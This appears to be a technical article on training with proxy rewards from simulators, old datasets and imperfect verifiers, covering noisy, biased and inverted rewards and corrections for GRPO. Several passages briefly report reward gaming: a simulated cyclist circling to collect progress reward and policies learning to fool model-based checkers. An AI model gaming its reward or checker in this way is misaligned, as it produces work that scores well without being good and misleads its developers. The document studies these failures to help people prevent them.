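# Reinforcement learning from cheap auxiliary data with misspecified proxy rewards

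## Target data, auxiliary data and their two reward functions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and shifts towards the actions that earned more. Engineers have used it to fly high-speed drones, control the plasma in fusion reactors and train language models to reason. It needs a great many trials, and those that carry the target reward, the one developers actually want, tend to be expensive. A real robot can fall and break, and a human expert may need an hour to judge one piece of work. Developers therefore take most of their training data from a cheaper source, such as a simulator, an old dataset or an automatic checker. These auxiliary data have their own reward, the proxy reward, which may differ from the target reward harmlessly or badly, and may even reward the opposite behaviour.

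### How a policy learns from reward

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP:

$$M = (\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, P, R, \gamma, \mu_0)$$

The set of states is $\mathcal{S}$ and the set of actions is $\mathcal{A}$. The dynamics $P(s' \mid s,a)$ give the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $R(s,a,s')$ is the reward for that transition. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less, and $\mu_0$ is the distribution of starting states. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

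A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Its expected return is the average discounted reward it collects over an episode of $T$ steps:

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\right]$$

An optimal policy is one that no other policy beats on $V$. To get near one, policy gradient methods give the policy adjustable parameters $\theta$ (usually the weights of a neural network), estimate which small change in $\theta$ would raise $V$, and take a step that way. The classic estimator is REINFORCE, which Williams published in 1992:

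$$\nabla_\theta V(\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} G_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right], \qquad G_t = \sum_{n=t}^{T-1} \gamma^n r_n$$

Here $r_n$ is the reward at step $n$. For each action the policy took, the formula finds the change in $\theta$ that makes the action more probable, weights that change by the reward that followed, and averages over many episodes.

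The reward determines the weight $G_t$ in this formula, so a wrong reward puts wrong weights on genuine experience. The dynamics $P$ do not appear explicitly, but they affect which states the policy visits and therefore which terms are averaged. If the dynamics are wrong, much of the average comes from experience that the target environment would rarely produce.

Language models fit the same scheme if the whole response to a prompt is treated as one action. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a verifier, which is a program or a second model, scores that response 1 or 0. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, describes the usual algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization. It samples several responses to one prompt and weights each by its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of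 the group's rewards.

### One task, two environments

In *A Multi-Fidelity Control Variate Approach for Policy Gradient Estimation*, Liu, Neary and colleagues (2025) model the problem as two MDPs with the same states, actions and discount factor. The high-fidelity environment has dynamics $P^h$ and reward $R^h$, and the low-fidelity environment has $P^l$ and $R^l$. The dynamics, the rewards or both may differ between the two. They assume that low-fidelity episodes can be generated freely, while high-fidelity episodes are scarce. They judge a policy by its value $V$ in the high-fidelity environment.

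Much research studies one difference at a time. *Localized Dynamics-Aware Domain Adaptation for Off-Dynamics Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines a large source dataset with a small target dataset under identical rewards, which is pure dynamics mismatch. *Provably Efficient Reward Transfer in Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Markov Decision Processes* (2025) takes the opposite case, a new reward function under unchanged dynamics. The separation is less clean than it looks, because the expected reward for an action is an average over what happens next:

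$$r(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, R(s,a,s')$$

*RIFT* (2026) points out that changing the dynamics $P$ can change $r(s,a)$, even when the rule for scoring transitions stays the same. For example, if the rule gives a robot reward for each metre it moves forward, the same motor command yields less reward on a slippery floor.

Mismatched dynamics and mismatched rewards still need different remedies. In *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues (2020) train classifiers to distinguish simulator transitions from target transitions, then penalise the policy in the simulator for transitions the classifiers identify as simulated. This works against false physics, but if the simulator had perfect physics and a negated reward, the classifiers would find no difference, the correction would be zero, and the policy would maximise the negated reward. Recomputing every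 reward in a simulator log with the target formula fixes the rewards, but it leaves in the log any transition in which the gripper passes through the cup.

In *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) apply the same split to agents that run on language models. For these agents, the dynamics gap consists of timeouts and partial failures of software tools, and a typical reward gap is a training score that counts accuracy but ignores delay and cost. To address the dynamics gap, they recommend randomising the simulator, learning corrections to its transitions, or training against a bounded range of possible dynamics. For the reward gap, they recommend reward shaping (extra rewards that guide learning) and small amounts of real data.

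### Three cases

**A robot and its simulator.** In an example from Khairy and Balaprakash (2022), *Multifidelity Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates*, a simulator that includes aerodynamic drag has higher fidelity than one with only the simple laws of motion, and data from the real robot have higher fidelity than both. Simulators usually differ from the real robot in both their data and their reward. According to Da, Turnau and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL*, simulators tend to supply complete observations and instant responses, whereas real sensors miss information and real machinery responds late. Designers also write the reward with the simulator in mind and leave out situations that arise only in reality. Da and colleagues define the sim-to-real gap as a policy's score in simulation minus its score in the real world, which is a useful measure but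 doesn't separate the causes of the gap.

**Expert judgment and an automatic checker.** When an expert and an automatic checker grade the same response, the only mismatch is in the reward. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured this mismatch on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that grades fixes to real software issues by running tests. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes. They would have merged only about half of those that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for the maintainers' own inconsistency, and their merge rate was on average about 24 percentage points below the automated score. They rejected some changes for style or project standards, which the tests do not cover, and others because they broke other code or failed to fix the issue. The AI systems dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had no chance to revise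 their work, so the result is better evidence about the checker than about what current systems can do.

The adjustment matters because the same maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that the projects had merged. Expert judgment is the target here, but it contains some noise.

Math checkers often make the opposite error and reject correct answers. For example, a program that compares strings may accept "1/2" but reject "0.5". On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, one rule-based checker in Gupta and Joshi's review rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model used as a checker accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) also found that rule-based checkers reject correct answers, but its model-based checkers were more accurate on fixed test sets. During training, however,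 policies learned to fool the model-based checkers. Which kind of checker is safer probably depends on the particular checker and problem set.

**A new task and an old labelled dataset.** Suppose a laboratory has thousands of recordings of a robot arm opening drawers and now wants it to stack blocks. The physics is the same, but the recorded rewards are for opening drawers. *Conservative Data Sharing for Multi-Task Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) studies relabelling, which replaces each old reward with the one the new task would have given. This requires a formula for the new reward. Without one, someone has to label the old data by hand, as *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data Sharing through Kernel Function Approximation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists fallbacks that need less hand labelling, including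 giving every unlabelled transition a reward of zero and using regression to predict the missing rewards from a few labelled ones. Each fallback creates a new proxy reward with its own errors. For instance, the zero label is wrong exactly where the old data contain a success at the new task.

### Reward changes that leave the best policy alone

Many differences between the proxy and target rewards do not change which policy is best. Multiplying every reward by a positive number $c$ multiplies every policy's return by $c$, so the same policy remains best. Adding a constant $b$ to every reward also leaves the best policy unchanged if all episodes last $T$ steps, because every return changes by the same $b(1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{T-1})$. If a policy can end the episode early, the constant can change which policy is best, because a positive $b$ favors longer episodes and a negative $b$ favors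 shorter ones.

A less obvious member of the family is potential-based shaping. Pick any function $\Phi(s)$ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state, and set

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. Along any episode the added terms cancel in pairs, and only the two ends survive:

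$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\left(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The starting state does not depend on the policy. The other term vanishes in an endless task if $\gamma<1$ and $\Phi$ is bounded. In an episodic task, the designer removes it by setting $\Phi$ to zero at the end of each episode.

The result grew out of a failure that Bahrpeyma (2026) recounts in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for progress towards a goal, and it learned to ride in circles, collecting the progress reward repeatedly. Potentials prevent this. Suppose two places have $\Phi(A)=0$ and $\Phi(B)=1$, with $\gamma=0.9$. Riding from A to B adds 0.9 and riding back adds −1. The second step is discounted by 0.9, so the lap adds exactly zero. A bonus for reaching B, with no penalty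 for leaving, would add reward on every lap.

Ng and colleagues also showed that an added reward of any other form can change the best policy in some environment. Within one particular environment more changes are safe, and Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly which. A proxy $R_2$ has the same optimal policies as the target $R_1$ if and only if some function $\Psi$ satisfies

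$$\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[R_2(s,a,s') + \gamma\Psi(s')\right] \le \Psi(s)$$

for every state and action, with equality exactly when $a$ is optimal under $R_1$. $\Psi(s)$ is then the best return obtainable from $s$ under the proxy, so the condition demands that the two rewards favour the same actions everywhere. Where no such $\Psi$ exists, the proxy is misspecified in the strict sense.

The strict sense is a weak requirement in practice because training rarely reaches the optimum, so the ranking of suboptimal policies also matters. Positive scaling and potential-based shaping preserve the whole ranking, while the wider class of transformations is only guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies.

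Dynamics mismatch is a further problem, because a proxy that passes every check in the simulator may still fail outside it. Skalse and colleagues proved that, if rewards can depend on the next state, two reward functions can agree on every action's expected reward in the simulator but differ arbitrarily in the target environment wherever the transition probabilities differ.

The theorem of Ng and colleagues also implies that potential-based shaping cannot correct a proxy reward whose best policy is wrong, because the shaped proxy has the same best policy. Shaping can speed up learning when rewards are rare, but correcting the policy requires information about the target reward.

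### Noisy, biased and inverted proxies

Call the proxy reward minus the target reward the error.

- A **noisy** proxy has random errors. In the simplest case they average zero for every state and action.
- A **biased** proxy has errors whose average depends on what the policy does, so a policy can raise its proxy return by changing the error and not the outcome.
- An **inverted** proxy reverses the order of outcomes.

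Gupta and Joshi call a right-or-wrong verifier's errors random if, given whether the answer is correct, they do not depend on the question or the response. They call errors systematic if they depend on some property of the response, such as its format or a keyword. Random errors do not average to zero, because they can only lower the reward for a correct answer and raise it for a wrong one. But their rate depends only on whether the answer is correct, so the expected reward is the true reward multiplied by a scale factor, plus a constant. The scale factor is the verifier's Youden index $J$, its true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate. If $J$ is negative, the proxy is inverted and rewards wrong answers more than correct ones on average.

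For example, a policy chooses once among three actions with target rewards of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.0. The noisy proxy adds zero-mean noise to each reward, the biased proxy adds 1.2 to the third action's reward, and the inverted proxy negates all three rewards.

| Reward | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Best action | Target reward of that action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
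| Noisy proxy (average) | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Biased proxy | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 3 | 0.0 |
| Inverted proxy | −1.0 | −0.6 | 0.0 | 3 | 0.0 |

Noise increases the amount of data needed to rank the actions but does not change their true ranking. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, action 3's reward exceeds action 1's about 24% of the time when each action is drawn once, but its average almost never does when each is drawn 100 times.

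The biased and inverted proxies both lead the policy to choose action 3, the worst action. The inverted proxy ranks every pair of actions in the wrong order, whereas the biased proxy raises only the reward for action 3 and still ranks action 1 above action 2. A policy without access to action 3 would therefore learn to prefer action 1 under the biased proxy. A smaller bias of 0.9 would have left action 1 ranked first, though action 3 would have overtaken action 2.

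The reward functions lead to different REINFORCE updates from the first step. If a policy has one adjustable preference per action and starts with equal probabilities, REINFORCE changes each preference in proportion to that action's reward minus the average reward. Under the target reward, these differences are about +0.47, +0.07 and −0.53 for actions 1, 2 and 3. Under the biased proxy they are +0.07, −0.33 and +0.27, so the preference for action 1 still rises a little at first, but the preference for action 3 rises more. Under the inverted proxy, all three differences have the opposite sign from those under the target reward.

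### What auxiliary data can be used for

How much damage a bad proxy does depends on how developers use it. In RLVR, the verifier's score is often the only training signal, and a policy trained only in simulation also learns from the proxy alone. Nothing in training then corrects the proxy's error, and in the example both the biased and the inverted proxy lead to action 3.

We can instead train the policy, or its estimates of how good each action is, in the auxiliary environment first and then continue training on target data. Khairy and Balaprakash observe that such methods generally assume the best achievable values in the two environments are close, which nobody can guarantee beforehand. After training on the inverted proxy, we would first have to use target data to undo the preference for action 3.

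A third way to use auxiliary data is as a control variate (a correlated quantity with a known average), which reduces the variance of the gradient estimate while the target reward remains the only objective. The two rewards need to be correlated but don't need to agree. When Liu and colleagues negated the low-fidelity reward in one task of their control-variate experiments, their method could still learn from it.

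Finally, developers can use the proxy as guidance and check it against the target reward. The proxy may help them shape the reward, propose candidate policies or decide what to explore, and they then use a limited supply of target data to choose which policy to keep. This check uses the target data that were too expensive to train on, so developers have to decide how much to use for learning and how much for checking.

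## Random errors in the proxy reward and how to correct them

Random errors are the least harmful fault a proxy reward can have, because a policy cannot exploit them by changing its behaviour. Mostly, they increase the amount of data needed for training. How much harm they do depends on details of the training setup that differ a lot between published experiments, which is why one study reports little damage from heavy noise and another reports a loss of 30 points.

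### Zero-mean noise

Suppose the proxy reports $\tilde r = r + \varepsilon$, where the error $\varepsilon$ averages zero for every state and action. In a one-step task, the expected REINFORCE update is then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(r+\varepsilon)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a)\right] = \nabla_\theta V + \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon \mid a]\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a)\right] = \nabla_\theta V$$

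The noise doesn't change the expected gradient estimate, but it adds variance to each sample. If the noise has variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ for every action, it increases the variance of a single-sample estimate by $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ times the average squared norm of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$. Averaging over $N$ samples divides this increase by $N$, so more data can always make up for the noise. Long episodes need more data because the return after an early action includes the errors from every later step.

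### False positives and false negatives

A verifier that outputs only 1 or 0 needs a different treatment, because its errors cannot average zero. Let $r^*$ be the target reward, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The false-positive rate $\rho^+$ is the probability that the verifier accepts a wrong answer, and the false-negative rate $\rho^-$ is the probability that it rejects a correct one. A correct answer therefore earns $1-\rho^-$ on average and a wrong answer earns $\rho^+$. One formula covers both cases:

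$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + J r^*, \qquad J = 1-\rho^+-\rho^-$$

This $J$ is the Youden index, since $1-\rho^-$ is the true-positive rate. If the policy answers correctly with probability $p$, its average proxy reward is $\rho^+ + Jp$. Subtracting that average from the expected reward of a single answer leaves

$$(\rho^+ + J r^*) - (\rho^+ + J p) = J\,(r^* - p)$$

The false-positive rate cancels, leaving the clean signal multiplied by $J$. With error rates of 0.1 and 0.3, for instance, $J$ is 0.6, so training receives on average 60% of the signal that a perfect verifier would give. This holds only for random errors. If the error rates also depend on what the answer looks like, the policy may be able to exploit them.

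Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) performs this subtraction automatically. In a group of $G$ responses to one question, the weight of response $i$, called its advantage, is

$$\hat A_i = \frac{\tilde r_i - \text{mean}(\tilde r_1,\dots,\tilde r_G)}{\text{std}(\tilde r_1,\dots,\tilde r_G)}$$

If all the responses earn the same reward, the question contributes nothing to the update. Most implementations add clipping, which limits how much an update can gain by changing the probability of any one response, and a KL penalty, which subtracts $\beta$ times a measure of how far the policy has moved from the starting model.

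El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) proved in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that noise multiplies the expected gradient by exactly $J$ in Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. In GRPO, which does, the factor is $J\sigma/\tilde\sigma$, where $\sigma$ and $\tilde\sigma$ are the standard deviations of the clean and noisy rewards. For error rates of 0.1 and 0.3, this factor is about 0.61 on questions the policy answers correctly 50% of the time, 0.39 at 5%, and 0.28 at 95%. Random errors therefore shrink the expected gradient most on very hard and very easy questions.

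### The sign of J

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, used the same quantities to predict the course of training on a single question. In the simplest version of their model, one parameter $z$ controls the probability of a correct answer through $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to $z$ is $1-p$ for a correct answer and $-p$ for a wrong one. If their average advantages are $A_c$ and $A_w$, the expected update to $z$ is proportional to

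$$p\,A_c\,(1-p) - (1-p)\,A_w\,p = p(1-p)\,(A_c - A_w)$$

On average, the noisy rewards of correct and wrong answers differ by $J$, and GRPO divides by $\tilde\sigma$, so $A_c - A_w = J/\tilde\sigma$. Converting a change in $z$ into a change in $p$ brings in another factor of $p(1-p)$. With learning rate $\eta$, the result is

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{J}{\tilde\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Everything on the right except $J$ is positive. If $J$ is positive, the probability of a correct answer rises towards 1. If $J$ is negative it falls to 0, and training destroys whatever ability the model had. At $J=0$ the expected change is zero and only the randomness of small groups moves the policy. (In practice GRPO does not hold steady under purely random rewards, as Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found, and some models even improve.)

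Rad and colleagues describe the effect of noise when $J>0$ as "rate, not fate": it slows learning but does not change where it ends. They estimate that training with $J=0.5$ takes about twice as many steps as with a perfect verifier. Their equations imply a larger slowdown late in training. With a perfect verifier, the remaining error shrinks in proportion to $1/t^2$, but with any false negatives it shrinks only as $1/t$. Cutting the remaining error to a tenth then multiplies the total training time by ten, compared with about three for a perfect verifier.

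With or without noise in the reward, if the model never answers a question correctly, $p$ is zero and stays there, because training has no correct answer to reinforce.

### Experiments with flipped rewards

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open language model, on 10,239 Python programming problems. They sampled eight responses per problem, flipped the verdicts independently and ran each setting five times. As predicted, accuracy on held-out problems rose when $J$ was positive, stayed roughly level when it was zero and fell when it was negative.

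The size of $J$ was a weaker guide to the score. According to Gupta and Joshi, at $J=0.3$ the model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards. The gap between 16.0 and 14.6 fits the equation above. When correct answers are rare, frequent false positives make the rewards more variable, so GRPO divides by a larger standard deviation and the signal shrinks. With $p=0.15$, a verifier with a false positive rate of 0.1 and a false negative rate of 0.6 gives about a third more signal than one with those rates swapped, though $J$ is 0.3 for both.

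Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) reported much more tolerance of random errors in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with PPO, an older algorithm that also uses clipping, and flipped the reward function's output for a random share of the questions. With 40% flipped, so that $J$ was 0.2, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. At 50%, where $J$ is zero, training failed. The 72% is less impressive because the same model passed 70% when its reward depended only on phrases such as "first, I need to".

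*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) disputes such claims of robustness. However, it mainly concerns wrong reference answers, which cause errors that depend on which answer the policy gives, so it doesn't refute the results for random flips.

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) make the most careful comparison of noise patterns. They trained Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B on MBPP, a set of short Python problems with three unit tests each, and scored the trained models with the correct tests. They added noise during training by flipping single test results, all the results of one response, one test's results across the whole group of responses, or every result in the group.

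Flipping whole groups left Qwen3 8B within 1 point of its clean score of 89.0 at every tested rate up to 20%, and about 2 points below it at 30%. The damage was clear from 40%. But flipping individual responses or test results at a rate of only 10% lowered the best score by 3.0 to 4.6 points across the two models.

These numbers are imprecise. The validation set has 90 problems, the 95% interval at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, and most of the comparisons between noise patterns rest on one or two runs. Plesner and colleagues left a penalty for badly formatted code intact at every noise level, so the models still received some accurate feedback even at 50% noise. A small check on graduate-level science questions gave a similar result. In one run each, Qwen3 8B peaked at 60.0% with clean rewards and 60.3% with 30% of groups flipped.

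El Mansouri and colleagues found the largest losses. They flipped the reward of each response independently, training two small models on GSM8K (school-level word problems) and three others on MATH (competition problems). In the worst case, Llama-3.2-1B fell from 65.69% to 34.98% with error rates of 0.4 and 0.5. The smallest loss was 0.2 points, for Llama-3.2-3B with rates of 0.3 and 0.4. The same model lost 1.75 points at the lower rates of 0.1 and 0.2, which suggests that differences of a point or two in these experiments are mostly chance.

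| Study | Model and task | What the noise flips | J | Clean score | Noisy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rad and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, Python | Single responses | 0.3 | 20.8 | 14.6 to 16.0 |
| Lv and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | Whole questions | 0.2 | 75.9 | 72.0 |
| Plesner and colleagues | Qwen3 8B, MBPP | Whole groups | 0.4 | 89.0 | 87.0 |
| Plesner and colleagues | Qwen3 8B, MBPP (best score) | Single responses | 0.8 | 90.0 | 86.4 |
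| El Mansouri and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | Single responses | 0.3 | 52.8 | 52.6 |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, MATH | Single responses | 0.3 | 52.2 | 24.9 |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | Single responses | 0.1 | 65.7 | 35.0 |

### Why the losses differ so much

$J$ does not determine these losses. Runs with $J=0.3$ lost between 0.2 and 27 points, and a run with $J=0.2$ lost only 4.

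**What the noise flips.** Reversing every right-or-wrong reward in a GRPO group turns each advantage into its negative. If this happens with probability $f$, the average advantage is

$$(1-f)\hat A + f(-\hat A) = (1-2f)\hat A$$

which is $J\hat A$ again. At 20% noise, four groups in five push the policy the right way and one pushes it the wrong way, for a net 60% of the clean signal. A group of eight wrong answers remains harmless, because the flip gives all eight the same reward and GRPO makes no update.

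Independent flips create false signals in groups with no correct answer. With a 10% false-positive rate, eight wrong answers have a 57% chance of including at least one that earns a reward. If exactly one does, the standard deviation of the group's rewards is small, so that answer receives an advantage of about 2.6. A correct answer in a group that is half right receives an advantage of only 1. These errors cancel over many groups, but they add a lot of variance, and a weak model facing hard questions produces many groups with no correct answer.

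Real verifiers probably fall between the two patterns. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a rule-based checker's failures had a correlation of 0.53 within groups of eight responses, though part of that may reflect how hard each question was. If the checker rejects every correct answer to a question because of its notation, the group's rewards are all zero, and the policy learns nothing from that question, whether true or false.

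The claim that random errors affect the "rate, not fate" of learning applies to training without a time limit. Experiments end after limited training, so a policy that learns more slowly has a lower score when training stops. Plesner and colleagues drew new flips each time a problem came up, so errors on their 374 training problems could average out over repeated passes.

*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested whether more computation closes the accuracy gap by varying the number of responses sampled per question, using two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K. The gap persisted. This is evidence against the optimistic reading, but it tests the theory only indirectly. Sampling more responses reduces the variance of each update, whereas according to the theory a noisy run needs more updates.

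**The KL penalty.** A KL penalty can make the loss permanent. Noise shrinks the reward signal by $J$ but leaves the penalty at full strength, which has the same effect on the final policy as dividing the penalty weight $\beta$ by $J$. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the best policy on a single question satisfies

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\,e^{J/\beta}$$

where $p_0$ is the starting model's probability of a correct answer. Take $p_0=0.2$ and $\beta=0.1$. The formula gives a final $p$ of almost 100% at $J=1$ and 99% at $J=0.6$, but only 40% at $J=0.1$. The penalty is almost harmless until the verifier becomes very poor.

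El Mansouri and colleagues proved the corresponding result for GRPO, that training with noisy rewards settles at a strictly lower accuracy than training without noise, however long it runs. Rad and colleagues predicted full recovery because their basic model has no KL penalty, so the two results do not conflict.

**Clipping.** El Mansouri and colleagues ran their main experiments without clipping, so a single misleading batch could change the policy a lot. Gupta and Joshi report that restoring clipping in a short run raised the score of noisy training by about 6 points. El Mansouri and colleagues concluded that clipping stabilises training but does not remove the errors, which seems right. Part of their largest losses may therefore come from the lack of clipping.

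The effect of noise varies by model. On the same task with the same error rates, Qwen3-4B lost 27 points and Llama-3.2-3B lost almost none. Gupta and Joshi report the reverse pattern in experiments by Lv and colleagues, where Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when rewards were flipped on 30% of questions, while Qwen2.5-7B tolerated 40%. Noise may not be the only cause of that collapse. When Plesner and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with clean rewards, its score peaked at 0.658 early on and then fell to 0.505, so the model is poorly suited to measuring the effect of noise.

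### The surrogate reward

If we know the two error rates, we can undo their effect on the average. Wang, Liu and Li (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, adapted a method from supervised learning that replaces each observed reward with a surrogate:

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \rho^+}{J}$$

Since the observed reward averages $\rho^+ + J r^*$, the surrogate averages exactly $r^*$. With $\rho^+=0.1$ and $\rho^-=0.3$, an accepted answer earns $0.9/0.6 = 1.5$ and a rejected one earns $-0.1/0.6 \approx -0.17$. The averages come out right:

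- The verifier accepts a correct answer 70% of the time, so it earns $0.7 \times 1.5 - 0.3 \times 0.17 = 1$.
- The verifier accepts a wrong answer 10% of the time, so it earns $0.1 \times 1.5 - 0.9 \times 0.17 = 0$.

The method works just as well for an inverted verifier. Suppose $\rho^+=0.8$ and $\rho^-=0.7$, so that the verifier accepts most wrong answers and rejects most correct ones. Then $J=-0.5$, an accepted answer gets a reward of $0.2/(-0.5) = -0.4$, and a rejected one gets $-0.8/(-0.5) = 1.6$. A correct answer still averages $0.3 \times (-0.4) + 0.7 \times 1.6 = 1$, and a wrong one averages 0. The correction treats rejection as evidence that an answer is correct. This verifier is as informative as one with $J=+0.5$, provided the developers know that it is inverted. They can find out by having an expert identify 20 correct and 20 wrong answers, because acceptance rates of about 30%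 and 80% would be easy to notice.

For rewards with more than two levels, Wang and colleagues use a confusion matrix $C$, whose entries give the probability of observing each level given the true one. The surrogate rewards are $C^{-1}R$, where $R$ lists the true levels. With two levels, the determinant of $C$ is $J$. Wang and colleagues proved that Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action, still converges to the best policy when it uses surrogate rewards. On five Atari games, the correction improved PPO's average score by 84.6% at a 10% error rate and by 80.8% at a 30% error rate.

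#### The cost of a small J

Dividing by $J$ amplifies the noise in the reward as well as the signal. With error rates of 0.4 and 0.5, $J$ is 0.1, and the surrogate rewards are 6 and −4. The reward for a correct answer still averages 1, but its standard deviation is 5. Wang and colleagues' bound on the number of samples needed grows as $1/J^2$, so it is about 3 times as large at $J=0.6$ and 100 times as large at $J=0.1$ as it is without errors ($J=1$). At $J=0$, no correction is possible because the verdicts contain no information.

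An uncorrected learner needs the extra data too, because the correction scales signal and noise equally and leaves their ratio unchanged. To limit the variance, Wang and colleagues suggest training on a weighted mixture of the observed and surrogate rewards, which introduces some bias.

The number of labeled answers needed to estimate the error rates grows at the same pace. By a bound from El Mansouri and colleagues, about 2,400 correct and 2,400 wrong answers are enough to estimate $J$ to within 10%, with 95% confidence, when $J$ is 0.6. At $J=0.1$, the bound rises to about 88,000 of each. These labels are target data, so the correction requires the least target data when the verifier least needs correcting.

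Wang and colleagues avoid hand labelling by observing the reward for the same state and action many times and inferring the true reward from the repeats. This works for a noisy sensor but not for a deterministic answer checker, which makes the same mistake every time it scores the same answer.

### Corrections inside GRPO

Surrogate rewards have no effect on standard GRPO if $J$ is positive. Subtracting the group average removes any constant, and dividing by the standard deviation removes any scale, so the advantages are the same as with the uncorrected rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues instead divide by an estimate of the clean standard deviation. To get it, they take the variance of the surrogate rewards and subtract the part that the random errors added. With Qwen3-0.6B on GSM8K and known error rates of 0.2 and 0.1, this raised accuracy from 75.73% to 77.88%, close to the 78.38% reached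 with clean rewards. Correcting the mean alone gave 75.44%.

For Dr. GRPO, which skips the division, they use the surrogate rewards directly. The method helped in every setting they reported. In the more realistic tests, they replaced the artificial flips with trained reward models and estimated each model's error rates from a fifth of the training set. The best result was on GSM8K, where Llama-3.2-1B went from 52.52% to 59.21% with a reward model that accepted only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39% of correct ones. On programming problems, with a reward model that accepted 53% of wrong solutions, one policy gained 1.5 points and the other 0.1.

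It is less clear why the correction helps. When all questions share one pair of error rates, subtracting the group average cancels $\rho^+$ again, so the correction only divides the advantage by $J$. An uncorrected run with its learning rate divided by $J$ and its KL weight multiplied by $J$ would make the same updates. The gains may therefore come from larger steps and a relatively weaker penalty, which developers could also get by tuning. This might explain why, with error rates of 0.1 and 0.2, Llama-3.2-1B reached 71.04% with the correction, well above the 65.69% it reached with perfect rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction acts as regularisation. A simpler explanation is that the original learning rate was too low or the KL penalty too strong for this model.

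The surrogate reward is useful in other situations. It reverses the direction of learning when $J$ is negative, and it restores the balance between the reward and any other terms in the objective, such as a formatting penalty. It also matters in tasks where the policy can end an episode early, because the false-positive rate then acts as a bonus for every extra step, which averaging over the group does not remove.

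Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, developed two corrections for GRPO. The backward correction is the surrogate reward, so it needs both error rates and becomes very noisy as $J$ approaches zero. The forward correction reweights the terms of the gradient and needs only the false-negative rate. One set of weights that achieves this is $\rho^-$ for an accepted answer and $-(1-\rho^-)$ for a rejected one. Their averages are

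$$\text{correct: } (1-\rho^-)\rho^- - \rho^-(1-\rho^-) = 0, \qquad \text{wrong: } \rho^+\rho^- - (1-\rho^+)(1-\rho^-) = -J$$

Each weight is the observed reward minus the true-positive rate. It is not divided by $J$, so it never exceeds 1 in size. On average, the update leaves correct answers alone and makes wrong ones less likely, which is the right direction whenever $J$ is positive. GRPO's normalisation would cancel this subtraction too, so Cai and colleagues apply both corrections after the normalisation.

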